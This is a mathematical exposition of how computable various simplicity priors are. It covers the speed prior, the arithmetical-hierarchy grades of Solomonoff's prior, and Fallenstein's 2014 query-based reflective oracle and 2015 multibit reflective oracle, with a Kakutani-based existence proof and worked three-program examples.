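Build a universal machine that, on the input consisting of $n+1$ ones and a zero, prints that same string, then simulates program number $n$ and prints another 0 each time the simulated program prints a digit. This input yields an infinite output exactly if program $n$ is circle-free. On inputs that begin with 00, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest, and on inputs that begin with 01 it does the same but flips every output bit. These two cases give equal probability to any string and its mirror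 image. So the difference

$$\overline{M}(1^{n+1}0)-\overline{M}(0^{n+1}1)$$

is $2^{-(n+2)}$ if program $n$ prints for ever and 0 if it doesn't. If $\overline{M}$ were limit-computable, a machine with a halting oracle could estimate this difference closely enough to tell the two cases apart. It would then decide which programs are circle-free, and no machine with only a halting oracle can do that.

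### Penalising running time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) gives up dominance and becomes computable in return. It runs programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs from the beginning for $2^{\,i-\ell(p)}$ steps. If $S_i(x)$ is the total weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the programs that print $x$ within phase $i$, then

$$S(x)=\sum_{i\ge 1}2^{-i}S_i(x).$$

Each phase takes finite time, and all the phases after the $n$-th together add at most $2^{-n}$ to $S$, so $S$ is estimable. A looping program doesn't prevent this because every phase cuts it off.

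The speed prior still loses probability, and may lose more than $M$ does. Suppose that A, B and C have the codes 0, 10 and 11 and print one bit per step. Then $S(01)=5/16$ and $S(010)=1/8$, so the probability of 0 after 01 is only 2/5. But a program can now compute the loss to any precision, so the prior remains computable after normalising, which again raises this probability to 1.

The speed prior $S$ gives a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's prior because it in effect assumes that the data come from a fast program. A program of length $\ell$ that needs $t$ steps to print $x$ contributes at least $2^{-2\ell}/t$ to $S(x)$, so the bound on the logarithmic loss includes a $\log_2 t$ term. Printing $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps, so $S$ gives every string of length $n$ a probability of at most $2/n$. It therefore doesn't dominate even the measure for the program that prints only zeros.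 Normalising $S$ can't restore dominance over all computable measures, because the result is still estimable and Hutter's theorem applies.

### Where the priors stand

Leike and Hutter place the first four priors in the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies incomputable functions by the halting oracles needed to compute them. The speed prior is included for comparison.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Conditional probability | Dominates all computable measures |
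|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | approximable from below | limit-computable | yes |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | limit-computable | limit-computable | yes |
| $\overline{M}$ | approximable from above with a halting oracle | limit-computable with a halting oracle | yes |
| $\overline{M}$, normalised | limit-computable with a halting oracle | limit-computable with a halting oracle | yes |
| Speed prior | estimable | estimable | no |

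The table gives the best possible grade for each of the first four, although for the two versions of $\overline{M}$ the proof covers only particular universal machines. Removing the programs that stop printing is exactly the repair one wanted, but it is the hardest to compute. Normalising is easier because it never has to identify those programs.

Leike and Hutter require any ideal predictor to be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary machine can then approximate it. Sterkenburg doubts that this helps much, because anyone who uses such a predictor has to stop the approximation and act on the current value. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, a machine can't produce the predictions.

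### Why a halting oracle only moves the problem

A halting oracle makes the predictions of $M$ computable. Hutter proves that a function is limit-computable if and only if a machine with a halting oracle can estimate it to any precision. The machine searches for a stage $m$ and a value $y$ such that every guess from stage $m$ on is within the required distance of $y$. The oracle can check each pair, because a program could run through those guesses and halt at the first one outside that distance.

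But a machine with the same halting oracle can generate a sequence $z$ that defeats the predictor. At each step, it estimates the probabilities that $M$ gives to the next bit and prints the less likely one. $M$ therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.6, so it never learns the sequence. Its guarantee covers only sequences generated by ordinary programs, not those generated by machines with an oracle.

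One can add machines with a halting oracle to the hypotheses. Levin's trimming works for them unchanged, because it doesn't depend on where the claims come from. The resulting prior dominates every semimeasure that such a machine can approximate from below. But the proofs about $M$ also carry over, so a halting oracle isn't enough to compute the new prior's conditional probabilities. Computing them requires an oracle for the halting problem of machines with a halting oracle, and with this stronger oracle one can again build a sequence that defeats the predictor.

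Hutter's theorem also rules out getting a limit-computable prior by mixing over *all* limit-computable measures. Sterkenburg asks why we shouldn't use such a mixture if we already accept a limit-computable prior, as we do when we normalise. The mixture exists, but it can't be limit-computable itself, because no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures.

Kusum states the general form for any deterministic oracle, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question. Machines with such an oracle can approximate a certain class of semimeasures from below. The optimal predictor for that class has conditional probabilities that are limit-computable with the oracle but not computable with it. An oracle for these machines' halting problem can compute those probabilities, but machines with this stronger oracle can approximate a larger class of semimeasures,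 and they again cannot compute the conditional probabilities of its optimal predictor.

Reflective oracles are meant to remove this mismatch by letting the predictor and its hypotheses use the same oracle. The sequence that defeated the other predictors depends on a definite answer about which bit is less likely. A reflective oracle need not give one when the predictor assigns each bit a probability of exactly 1/2. It may answer with a fair coin flip instead, as with the liar machine. The next bit is then random, so 1/2 is the correct prediction.

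## The first reflective prior: admitting only programs that print under every oracle

The current definition of a reflective oracle leaves the answer open wherever a machine may fail to return a bit. An earlier version by Fallenstein required the oracle to answer "false" to every question about a machine that might run forever. Oracle machines could use this rule to keep looping programs out of a simplicity prior. The halting theorem doesn't forbid this, because the test for looping concerns what a program does with every possible oracle rather than with the one in use.

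### An oracle that answers only about queries

Fallenstein's post of 15 November 2014 still described the oracle in the language of set theory. In a comment, Paul Christiano suggested using probabilistic Turing machines, which computer scientists would find easier to follow. He had discussed the idea with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. His oracle takes a machine and a number $n$ and returns a fraction within $1/n$ of the machine's probability of returning 1. If the machine may fail to halt, the oracle can count the runs that never halt as returning 1 or as not returning 1.

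Fallenstein simplified this oracle in one post and built a simplicity prior on it in another. The digest by jessicata lists them in that order. Both posts appeared between 15 November 2014 and 25 January 2015, when Fallenstein published a replacement.

The simplified definition starts from a *query*, an oracle machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1 whatever oracle is plugged in. Let $P(M,O)$ be the probability that the query $M$ returns 1 when it runs with oracle $O$. A question to the oracle is a pair $(M,p)$, and a reflective oracle in the 2014 sense answers

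- "true" if $M$ is a query and $P(M,O)>p$,
- "false" if $M$ is a query and $P(M,O)<p$,
- at random, with any bias, if $M$ is a query and $P(M,O)=p$,
- "false", for every $p$, if $M$ is not a query.

Fallenstein proved that such oracles exist with the same kind of fixed-point argument used for the later ones. Whether a machine is a query doesn't depend on the oracle, so the last rule only sets some of the answers to a constant and doesn't break the argument.

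### How "false" becomes a test

To test a machine $X$, we build a machine $X'$ that runs $X$ and returns 1 if $X$ halts. Then we ask the oracle about $(X',0)$. If $X$ halts with probability 1 under every oracle, $X'$ is a query that returns 1 with probability 1, which is more than 0, so the oracle must answer "true". Otherwise $X'$ is not a query, and the oracle must answer "false". The test makes a single oracle call, so it always halts.

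An ordinary program makes no oracle calls, so it behaves the same way under every oracle. For such a program, the test decides whether it halts with probability 1. If the program also flips no coins, this is Turing's halting problem.

The diagonal argument gives no contradiction for machines that consult the oracle. Let $E$ be a machine that applies the test to itself, loops if the answer is "true" and halts if it is "false". $E$ would loop with an oracle that always answers "true", so it is not a query, and the real oracle answers "false". $E$ then halts, but the answer is still correct, because "false" means only that $E$ would fail to halt under *some* oracle.

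A retry machine that repeats this test on itself until the answer is "true" isn't a query either, because an oracle that always answers "false" would keep it running forever. The real oracle does answer "false" every time, so the machine loops. For a machine that consults the oracle, then, "true" guarantees that it halts, but "false" means it may either halt or loop.

### The power of a double halting oracle

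The comments on Fallenstein's post discuss how hard it is to recognise queries. An oracle for this task is equivalent to a *double halting oracle*, which decides halting for machines that have an ordinary halting oracle. Like Turing's oracle of 1939, it can settle any statement of the form "for every $m$ there is an $n$ such that $\varphi(m,n)$", where a program can check $\varphi$.

Recognising queries is enough to settle such statements. A machine can pick $m$ at random, giving every number a positive chance, then search for an $n$ that satisfies $\varphi(m,n)$ and return 1 when it finds one. This machine always halts if the statement is true, but loops whenever it picks an $m$ for which the statement fails, so it is a query exactly if the statement is true. For example, a machine that picks a random $m$ and searches for twin primes above it is a query exactly if there are infinitely many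 twin primes.

The other direction is less obvious, because the definition of a query ranges over uncountably many oracles. We can write an oracle's answer probabilities in binary on an infinite tape, and a machine can simulate a call by comparing these digits with coin flips. Then $M$ is a query if

(A) for every tape and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a time $t$ by which $M$ has halted with probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

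The argument shows that this is equivalent to a simpler condition:

(B) for every $\varepsilon>0$, there is one time $t$ that works for all tapes.

Clearly (B) implies (A). Suppose that (B) fails for some $\varepsilon$. Then for every $t$ there is a tape on which $M$ is still running after $t$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Infinitely many of these tapes share the same first digit, infinitely many of those share the same second digit, and so on. These shared digits form a new tape. For any $t$, some tape on which $M$ runs for longer than $t$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$ has the same digits as the new tape in every cell that $M$ can reach in $t$ steps. So $M$ is still running on the new tape after $t$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. This is true for every $t$, which contradicts (A).

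In $t$ steps, $M$ can read only finitely many cells and flip finitely many coins, so a program can check whether a given $t$ works by trying all the cases. We need only consider $\varepsilon=1/k$ for whole numbers $k$. Condition (B) then has the form "for every $k$ there is a $t$ such that...", which a double halting oracle can decide. The comment with this argument includes a caveat that the maths was done quickly and without careful checking, but both directions hold up.

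### Testing for programs that print for ever

A simplicity prior needs programs that print forever rather than halt. Fallenstein defined a *hypothesis* as an oracle machine that prints an infinite string with probability 1 under every oracle. The prior draws a program from those that implement hypotheses, with probability proportional to $2^{-\ell}$ for a program of length $\ell$, and runs it with the real oracle.

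To test whether a machine $H$ is a hypothesis, we build a machine $W$ that does the following.

1. Pick a number $n$ at random, from a distribution that gives arbitrarily large numbers a positive chance.
2. Run $H$ until it has printed $n$ bits, then return 1.
3. If $H$ halts before that, loop.

Then we ask the oracle about $(W,0)$. If $H$ is a hypothesis, it eventually prints $n$ bits for every $n$, so $W$ is a query that always returns 1 and the answer is "true". If $H$ isn't a hypothesis, under some oracle it has a positive chance of stopping after finitely many bits. $W$ has a positive chance of picking an $n$ larger than that number of bits, so $W$ may loop under that oracle and the answer is "false".

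In the three-program example, program B prints 01 and then loops. If $W$ picks $n=1,2,3,\dots$ with probabilities $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \dots$, it picks a number above 2 with probability 1/4 and then waits forever. B therefore fails the test, while A and C pass. For ordinary deterministic programs, the test decides Turing's circle-free problem, which a halting oracle can't decide.

### Why the sampler must also be a hypothesis

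With this test, a machine $S$ can draw a program, check it and run it. We also want the probabilities of its outputs, such as the probability that the output begins with 0111010, and the oracle should be able to supply them. Let $Q$ run $S$ until $S$ has printed seven bits and return 1 if they are 0111010. We could then find the probability to any precision by asking the oracle about $(Q,p)$ for different thresholds $p$.

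This works only if $Q$ is a query. Under a bad oracle, the test may admit a program that loops, and then $S$ prints nothing and $Q$ never halts. So $Q$ isn't a query, and the *real* oracle answers "false" at every threshold, including 0. It would give the same answers for any other seven-bit string, as if $S$ never printed anything.

A later commenter asked why this application needed halting machines, since AIXI's own hypotheses are semimeasures. It needed them because the 2014 oracle gives no useful answers about a sampler that has any chance of looping under some oracle. $S$ therefore has to print for ever even when the oracle is wrong about which programs are hypotheses.

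### The protected run

Fallenstein's solution avoids running the chosen program directly. Let $Q$ now be the machine that runs $H$ until it prints its first bit, then returns that bit. To print a first bit for $H$, start with the threshold $p=0.5$ and repeat these steps.

1. Ask the oracle about $(Q,p)$ and flip a fair coin.
2. On heads, print 1 if the answer was "true" and 0 if it was "false", and stop.
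3. On tails, move $p$ to the middle of the upper half of the remaining interval if the answer was "true", or of the lower half if it was "false".

The remaining interval starts as the whole range from 0 to 1, so the next threshold is 0.75 or 0.25. Every round has a 50 per cent chance of printing a bit, so the procedure eventually prints a bit with probability 1 under any oracle.

Under a reflective oracle, the bit also has the right distribution. Suppose $H$ is a hypothesis whose first bit is 1 with probability 0.3.

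| Round | Threshold | Answer | Bit printed on heads | Chance of stopping in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | false | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | true | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.375 | false | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | false | 0 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | true | 1 | 1/32 |
| 6 | 0.296875 | true | 1 | 1/64 |

After that the answers continue with two falses, two trues, and so on. The total probability of printing 1 is

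$$\frac14+\left(\frac1{32}+\frac1{64}\right)+\left(\frac1{512}+\frac1{1024}\right)+\cdots=\frac14+\frac{3}{64}\cdot\frac{1}{1-1/16}=0.25+0.05=0.3.$$

This works because the answers are the binary digits of 0.3 (0.010011001...), and the procedure stops at the $k$-th digit with probability $2^{-k}$.

If the probability equals one of the thresholds, the oracle may answer at random there, but the result is the same. Suppose the first bit of $H$ is 1 with probability 0.5. If the oracle answers "true" at 0.5, all later thresholds are higher and get the answer "false", so the procedure prints 1 with probability 1/2. If it answers "false", all later thresholds are lower and get the answer "true", so the procedure prints 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

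For the second bit, Fallenstein applied the same procedure to a different machine. This machine runs $H$ until $H$ prints its first bit. If that bit differs from the one already printed, the machine starts again. Otherwise, it returns $H$'s second bit. Later bits work the same way.

This step has a gap, because the restarting machine may not be a query even when $H$ is a hypothesis. Suppose $H$ calls the oracle to check whether a fair coin gives 1 with probability above 1/4, prints 1 if the answer is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and then prints 1s for ever. $H$ prints for ever under every oracle, and under a reflective one it prints 111... But under an oracle that always answers "false", its first bit is always 0, so a machine that restarts until the first bit is 1 never stops, and is therefore not a query. The real oracle answers "false" about this machine at every threshold, and the protected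 run prints 10 where $H$ prints 11.

We can close the gap by asking about whole prefixes. We first draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, using as many coin flips as needed, and keep it for the whole run. If the output so far is $x$, we consider the machine that runs $H$ until it has printed one more bit than $x$ has, and returns 1 if that output, read as a binary number, is at least $x1$. This machine never restarts, so it is a query whenever $H$ is a hypothesis. We use threshold questions to narrow down its probability of returning 1 until $u$ falls outside the remaining interval, then print 1 if $u$ is below the interval and 0 if it is above.

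Under any oracle, the interval keeps halving, so this ends with probability 1. Under a reflective oracle, it gives every prefix the same probability as $H$ does. In the example, $H$ prints at least 11 with probability 1, so the second bit is now 1.

### Marking the programs that pass

If $S$ drew another program whenever one failed the test, it would never print a bit under an oracle that always answers "false", because every program would fail. $S$ would then not be a hypothesis, and the real oracle would give no useful answers about it.

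Fallenstein's solution, which the post itself calls a "kludge", draws only once.

1. Draw a program at random and apply the hypothesis test.
2. If the answer is "false", print zeros for ever.
3. If the answer is "true", print a single 1, then the protected run of the program.

$S$ now prints forever under every oracle, so we can use the real oracle to find the probability of any prefix. The leading 1 marks the programs that passed, so the prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that $S$ prints $1x$ divided by the probability that its first bit is 1.

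In the three-program example, $S$ prints 1 followed by 010101... with probability 1/2, 1 followed by 111... with probability 1/4, and only zeros with probability 1/4. The first bit is therefore 1 with probability 3/4. Dividing the first two probabilities by 3/4 gives A probability 2/3 and C probability 1/3, the same as if B had been removed by hand.

$S$ would also pass its own test, because it is an oracle machine that prints forever under every oracle. $S$ can therefore draw itself as a hypothesis, which a predictor that tested its hypotheses with a halting oracle could not do.

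Dominance alone does not require the test or the leading 1. Suppose that $S$ gave every program a protected run. If some oracle could stop a program from printing its next bit, the questions about that bit would not concern a query. The real oracle would answer "false" to all of them, and the run would print 0 from then on. The output would still be infinite, and each hypothesis would still get at least its own weight. But strings that end in zeros would get extra weight from programs that the test would have excluded. Fallenstein and colleagues later kept the coin flips and threshold questions in their reflective version of Solomonoff induction, but used a different oracle and no hypothesis test.

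### What the restriction excludes

The prior excludes every program that prints forever under the real oracle but not under all the others. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether a fair coin gives 1 with probability above 1/4, then print 1s forever if the answer is "true" and loop without printing if it is "false". A reflective oracle always answers "true", so the program never loops in practice, but the prior still excludes it because an incorrect oracle could answer "false".

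This program is easy to fix by making it print zeros instead of looping. Its output under the real oracle stays the same, and the prior now admits it. Programs that use the oracle to decide how long to wait are harder to fix. One such program uses the oracle to find out which of the first $n$ ordinary programs halt, runs those to the end, and only then prints its $n$-th bit. It prints for ever under the real oracle, but under an oracle that always answers "true", it would wait for a program that never halts.

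Under condition (B), for any query and any $\varepsilon$, a program can try $t = 1, 2, 3$ and so on until it finds a time that works for all oracles. So there is a computable limit, the same for every oracle, on how long a hypothesis is likely to take to print its $n$-th bit. The program that waits for others to halt exceeds every such limit, because otherwise an ordinary program could use the limit to solve the halting problem.

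Turing's 1936 diagonal program is another example if it uses the test to list the hypotheses. Every program on the list prints for ever under the real oracle, so the diagonal program does too. But it can't be on its own list, so it isn't a hypothesis. The test rejects it correctly, because a bad oracle would put looping programs on the list and the diagonal program would get stuck running one.

The restriction also excludes programs that only sometimes loop. If a machine flips a coin, then prints 1s forever on heads and loops on tails, Solomonoff's prior still counts the runs that come up heads. The first reflective prior gives this machine no weight, and would give it none even if it looped only once in a million runs.

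If the definition required only that a program print forever under every *reflective* oracle, no reflective oracle could exist. Suppose one did, and let $E$ again test itself, loop on "true" and halt on "false". The rule fixes the answer, so all reflective oracles agree on it. If they answer "true", $E$ loops under all of them and the answer should have been "false". If they answer "false", $E$ halts under all of them and the answer should have been "true". The 2014 definition avoids this contradiction only because it includes oracles that give wrong answers.

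### Christiano's objection

Christiano questioned whether the restriction to queries was needed. He proposed leaving the oracle's answer arbitrary to the extent that a machine fails to halt under the real oracle, much as in his original comment. He conceded that such an oracle would be harder to use for AIXI without a further restriction, such as a limit on the computational complexity of the world. This limit could still be exponentially larger than the agent's complexity. But he thought the simpler definition might be useful elsewhere, since most practising computer scientists don't much care about the difference between "infinite" and "doubly exponential".

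Fallenstein replied that AIXI was not a serious obstacle, because one could also give the machines a double halting oracle for ordinary Turing machines and recover the same power. Fallenstein had considered this and chosen the "false" rule only because it seemed slightly more elegant.

The equivalence with a double halting oracle supports this reply only if the definition of a query also covers wrong versions of that oracle, because the machines under test could now call it too. If the definition assumed the correct version, the test would have to decide halting for machines with a double halting oracle, and by the usual diagonal argument a double halting oracle can't do that.

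Christiano and Fallenstein also disagreed about the existence proof. Christiano thought Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to continuous functions, would be enough. Fallenstein pointed out that the answer to a threshold question jumps from "false" to "true" as the probability passes the threshold. A proof for exact answers therefore needs Kakutani's theorem, which allows a range of values at the jump.

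But Fallenstein found that the protected run could provide the continuity that the proof needed for machines that may not halt. The probability that this run prints 1 is a sum over the oracle's possible answers, in which each round counts half as much as the one before. Small changes in the answer probabilities therefore change the sum only slightly, and it is well defined even if the machine loops. By 25 January 2015, Fallenstein had dropped the restriction on queries, and with it the need to test programs before running them.

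## Filling in the missing bits instead of testing for loops

In January 2015, Fallenstein replaced the test for looping with a convention. The new oracle treats every program as if it printed for ever. While a program prints, the oracle's answers must match its output. If the program stops printing, the oracle fills in probabilities for the missing bits. A simplicity prior can then draw any program, including those that loop, and still be a measure.

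### The multibit oracle

The 2014 oracle answered questions about a single returned bit. The new *multibit* oracle answers questions about strings of output. Each question consists of a machine $M$, a finite string $x$ and a rational threshold $p$, and asks whether the output of $M$ begins with $x$ with probability greater than $p$.

It is hard to decide how the oracle should answer questions about a machine like program B, which prints 01 and then loops. Its output begins with 01 with probability 1, but with 010 or 011 with probability 0. If the oracle's answers matched these numbers, probability would be lost after 01, as it is in Solomonoff's prior. The oracle therefore has two parts.

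- $Q(M,x,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to the question $(M,x,p)$.
- $E_M$ is a measure on infinite strings, and there is one for each machine. $E_M(x)$ is the probability that the oracle attributes to the output of $M$ beginning with $x$.

Machines never see $E_M$ directly. They only get yes-or-no answers, but they can narrow down $E_M(x)$ by asking about different thresholds.

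$E_M$ loses no probability, even for a machine that never prints anything. The answers have to agree with it:

$$E_M(x)>p \implies Q(M,x,p)=1, \qquad E_M(x)<p \implies Q(M,x,p)=0.$$

At exact equality, the oracle may answer at random with any bias, as before.

The remaining condition connects $E_M$ to what the machine does. Let $P_M(x)$ be the real probability that the output of $M$ begins with $x$ when $M$ runs with this oracle. The *fill-in rule* is

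$$E_M(x)\ge P_M(x) \quad\text{for every string } x.$$

The lower bounds also imply upper bounds. The probabilities of all strings of the same length add up to 1, so lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on $x$. For program B, the rule requires $E_B(01)=1$, so strings that begin with 00 or 1 have probability 0. The rule doesn't restrict how the probability of 01 splits between 010 and 011.

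$E_M(x)$ exceeds $P_M(x)$ by at most the probability that $M$ prints some shorter beginning of $x$ and then stops. The oracle can therefore add probability only after the real output has ended. If $M$ prints forever with probability 1, then $E_M=P_M$.

### One step at a time

The fill-in rule refers to the whole future of a run, which makes it awkward to work with. Fallenstein derives it from conditions that involve only one step at a time. To state them, we include the tape contents in a machine's description, so that one step of $M$ gives a new machine $N$.

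| First step of $M$ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation, leading to $N$ | $E_M(x)=E_N(x)$ |
| Prints the bit $b$, leading to $N$ | $E_M(bx)=E_N(x)$, and strings that begin with the other bit get probability 0 |
| Flips a fair coin, leading to $N$ or $N'$ | $E_M(x)=\tfrac12E_N(x)+\tfrac12E_{N'}(x)$ |
| Asks the oracle a question with chance $a$ of "yes", leading to $N$ on "yes" and $N'$ on "no" | $E_M(x)=a\,E_N(x)+(1-a)\,E_{N'}(x)$ |

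The real probabilities $P_M$ satisfy all of these equations, but they aren't the only solution. A looping machine passes through a series of states $N_1, N_2, N_3,\dots$ without printing. The first condition requires only that $E_{N_1}=E_{N_2}=E_{N_3}=\dots$, and any measure will do as long as it is the same one throughout. The oracle can therefore pick any continuation for a looping machine, but it can't change its choice while the machine goes on looping. (A machine that halts early fits the same scheme if we let it stay in its final state for ever.)

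The post states that the fill-in rule follows by induction but omits the short proof. We show that, for every $T$, $E_M(x)$ is at least the probability that $M$ prints $x$ within $T$ steps.

- For $T=0$, the machine has printed nothing yet. The probability is 1 for the empty string and 0 for every other string, so the claim holds.
- Suppose the claim holds for $T$ and for every machine. If $M$ first prints a 0, it prints $0y$ within $T+1$ steps exactly when $N$ prints $y$ within $T$ steps. The probability of this is at most $E_N(y)$, which equals $E_M(0y)$. An ordinary step changes nothing. For a coin flip or an oracle call, $E_M$ averages the two next states with the same weights as the real probabilities do. (For oracle calls, this relies on the independence of separate calls.) The claim therefore holds for $T+1$.

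Letting $T$ grow gives the fill-in rule.

### Drawing any program at all

With this oracle, the sampler $S$ for the prior has two steps.

1. Draw an oracle machine $M$ at random, with probability $w_M$ proportional to $2^{-\ell(M)}$.
2. Run it and copy its output.

The prior probability of a string $x$ is $E_S(x)$. $S$ sometimes loops, because the program it draws may loop. This no longer matters, because the prior is the measure that the oracle attributes to $S$, and any oracle machine can estimate $E_S(x)$ to any precision by asking threshold questions about $S$. The hypothesis test, the protected run and the leading 1 of the first reflective prior are no longer needed.

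Dominance takes one line. $S$ draws $M$ with probability $w_M$ and then prints whatever $M$ prints, so

$$E_S(x)\ \ge\ P_S(x)\ \ge\ w_M\,P_M(x).$$

The first inequality is the fill-in rule applied to $S$. Any output the oracle fills in for looping programs can only add to the probability of a string, so it can't weaken the guarantee for the programs that print. The machine $M$ can be any oracle machine, including $S$ itself or one that queries the oracle about $S$. If $M$ loops on some runs, the prior still counts the runs on which it prints, whereas the first reflective prior would have excluded $M$.

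In the three-program example, $S$ draws A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Let $f$ be the probability that the oracle gives to 0 as the third bit when $S$ is running B. No program stops before its second bit, so $E_S(01)$ is 3/4 whatever the oracle does. The string 010 gets 1/2 from A and $f/4$ from B, and the probability of 0 after 01 is

$$\frac{E_S(010)}{E_S(01)}=\frac{1/2+f/4}{3/4}=\frac{2+f}{3}.$$

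The probability of a 0 after 01 can be anything from 2/3 to 1, depending on $f$. With $f=1$, the prediction is the same as after normalising. With $f=0$, the probability of a 1 is 1/3, although no program prints 011.

Every value of $f$ occurs under some reflective oracle. Fallenstein's existence theorem lets us fix some of an oracle's values in advance, provided that the conditions can always hold alongside them. We can choose any single measure for all the states that $S$ passes through after B has printed 01, because they only have to share the same one. Two reflective oracles can therefore turn the same sampler into different priors.

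A bad choice of $f$ does limited harm. Suppose A generates the sequence 010101... The prior gives the first bit a probability of 3/4, for a loss of $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.42$ bits. If $f=0$, the prior gives the third bit a probability of 2/3, which adds 0.58 bits. The third bit rules out the invented continuation of B, so every later prediction is certain. The total loss is exactly 1 bit, the most that dominance allows for a program of weight 1/2. If the oracle instead gave B the same continuation as A, the loss would stay at 0.42 bits.

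### Why such an oracle exists

The conditions on the oracle are circular. The answers $Q$ depend on the measures $E$, and the measures depend on the answers, because machines consult the oracle as they run. To handle the circle, Fallenstein first separates the oracle that machines consult from the oracle that describes them. Take two oracles, $O=(Q,E)$ and $O'=(Q',E')$. We say that $O'$ *reflects* $O$ if

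- the answers $Q'$ are correct about $E$, so that $Q'(M,x,p)$ is 1 if $E_M(x)>p$ and 0 if $E_M(x)<p$, and
- the measures $E'$ follow from $E$ and $Q$ by the one-step conditions. For example, if $M$ first asks a question to which $O$ answers "yes" with probability $a$, then $E'_M(x)=a\,E_N(x)+(1-a)\,E_{N'}(x)$.

An oracle is reflective if it reflects itself. Let $F(O)$ be the set of all oracles that reflect $O$. We are looking for a fixed point of $F$, meaning an $O$ that belongs to $F(O)$.

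The liar machine is the simplest case to picture. Its oracle question has a single unknown $a$, the probability that the oracle answers "more likely to return 1". The correct answer is 1 if $a<1/2$ and 0 if $a>1/2$, and any number from 0 to 1 is correct at $a=1/2$. The graph of correct answers is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at $a=1/2$ and a horizontal line at height 0. The vertical part crosses the diagonal at 1/2, which is the fixed point. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at $a=1/2$, the graph would have no vertical part and would jump across the diagonal without meeting it.

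Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many dimensions, and the proof uses a version for infinitely many. The theorem guarantees a fixed point if three conditions hold.

The space of oracles must be non-empty, convex and compact. An oracle is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each question and one for each pair of a machine and a string, where the entries for $E_M$ form a measure. The list is countable because there are countably many machines, finite strings and rational thresholds.

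The space is non-empty because, for example, every machine can be given the fair-coin measure. It is convex because a weighted average of two oracles still satisfies the equations $E_M(\epsilon)=1$ and $E_M(x)=E_M(x0)+E_M(x1)$, so it is also an oracle. It is compact because any sequence of oracles has a subsequence in which every entry converges, and the limits satisfy the same equations.

**The set of correct oracles.** For each $O$, the set $F(O)$ must be non-empty, closed and convex. The one-step conditions leave exactly one possible $E'$, which is again a measure. They fix each entry of $Q'$ at either 0 or 1, unless there is a tie, in which case the entry can be anything from 0 to 1. So $F(O)$ always contains at least one oracle, and the average of any two oracles in $F(O)$ is also in $F(O)$. The oracle needs to be able to randomise because, if it could answer only "yes" or "no" at a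 tie, the average of those two correct answers would not be correct.

Suppose that $O_1,O_2,\dots$ converges to $O$, that $O'_1,O'_2,\dots$ converges to $O'$, and that each $O'_n$ reflects $O_n$. To prove that the graph is closed, we have to show that $O'$ reflects $O$.

For the one-step conditions, we take the limit of both sides of each equation. Both sides converge because they contain only sums and products of entries. For the answers, suppose that $E_M(x)>p$ in the limiting oracle $O$. Then the corresponding entry of $O_n$ is also above $p$ for all sufficiently large $n$. For those $n$, $O'_n$ answers "yes" with certainty, so $O'$ does too. The same argument works for $E_M(x)<p$, with "no" in place of "yes", and at equality there is nothing to check.

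All three requirements hold, so a reflective oracle exists. Cole Wyeth addressed the last requirement in a comment on Fallenstein's post. He believed that stating the theorem with a closed graph requires a space where some measure of distance determines convergence. The space of countable lists of numbers has such a measure, but the space of uncountable lists might not.

### A retry machine with an invented output

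This proof would fail if it used the real probabilities $P_M$ without the invented ones. To see why, let $V$ be a retry machine that does the following.

1. Ask the oracle whether $V$'s output begins with 1 with probability above 1/2.
2. If the answer is "no", go back to step 1.
3. If the answer is "yes", print zeros for ever.

Let $q$ be the chance of the answer "yes" and $v=E_V(1)$ the probability that the oracle attributes to $V$ printing a 1. After a "yes", the first bit is 0, so this branch contributes nothing to $v$. After a "no", $V$ is back where it started, and the probability of a 1 is again $v$. The one-step conditions therefore give

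$$v = q\cdot 0+(1-q)\,v=(1-q)\,v.$$

- Suppose $q>0$. Then the equation gives $v=0$. This is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer "no" with certainty and $q=0$, a contradiction.
- Suppose $q=0$. Then the equation becomes $v=v$ and imposes nothing. The answer "no" is correct as long as $v$ is at most 1/2.

So $q$ must be 0 and $v$ can be any number from 0 to 1/2. Even at $v=1/2$, where the threshold rule would allow random answers, the oracle must always answer "no", because any chance of a "yes" would force $v$ down to 0. Under every reflective oracle, $V$ queries the oracle forever and prints nothing. The oracle still treats $V$'s first bit as 1 with probability $v$ and 0 with probability $1-v$.

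The real probability that $V$ prints a 0 is 1 for every positive $q$, however small, because a "yes" eventually arrives, but it drops to 0 at $q=0$. If we used real probabilities instead of $E$, the graph would therefore not be closed and Kakutani's theorem would not apply. With $E$, the value 1 is still allowed at $q=0$, because the oracle may attribute a 0 to a machine that loops.

The same proof does not give a reliable loop tester. One could assign every machine $M$ a number $H_M$ for its probability of halting, equal to 1 if the machine has halted and subject to the same one-step conditions otherwise. The same argument shows that a fixed point exists, and the same induction shows that $H_M$ is at least the real halting probability, but it may be larger.

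The retry machine $R$ asks whether it loops with probability above $p$, repeats on "no" and halts on "yes". If $q$ is now its chance of a "yes", the conditions give $H_R=q+(1-q)H_R$, so either $q=0$ or $H_R=1$. If $q$ were positive, $H_R$ would be 1 and the oracle would have to answer "no", contradicting $q>0$. So $q=0$ and $R$ always loops, yet the oracle assigns it a halting probability of at least $1-p$. The proof does produce an oracle, but that oracle counts some looping machines as halting. A real loop tester would need the smallest solution of the equation for $H_R$, which jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $q$ is positive.

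### One bit at a time

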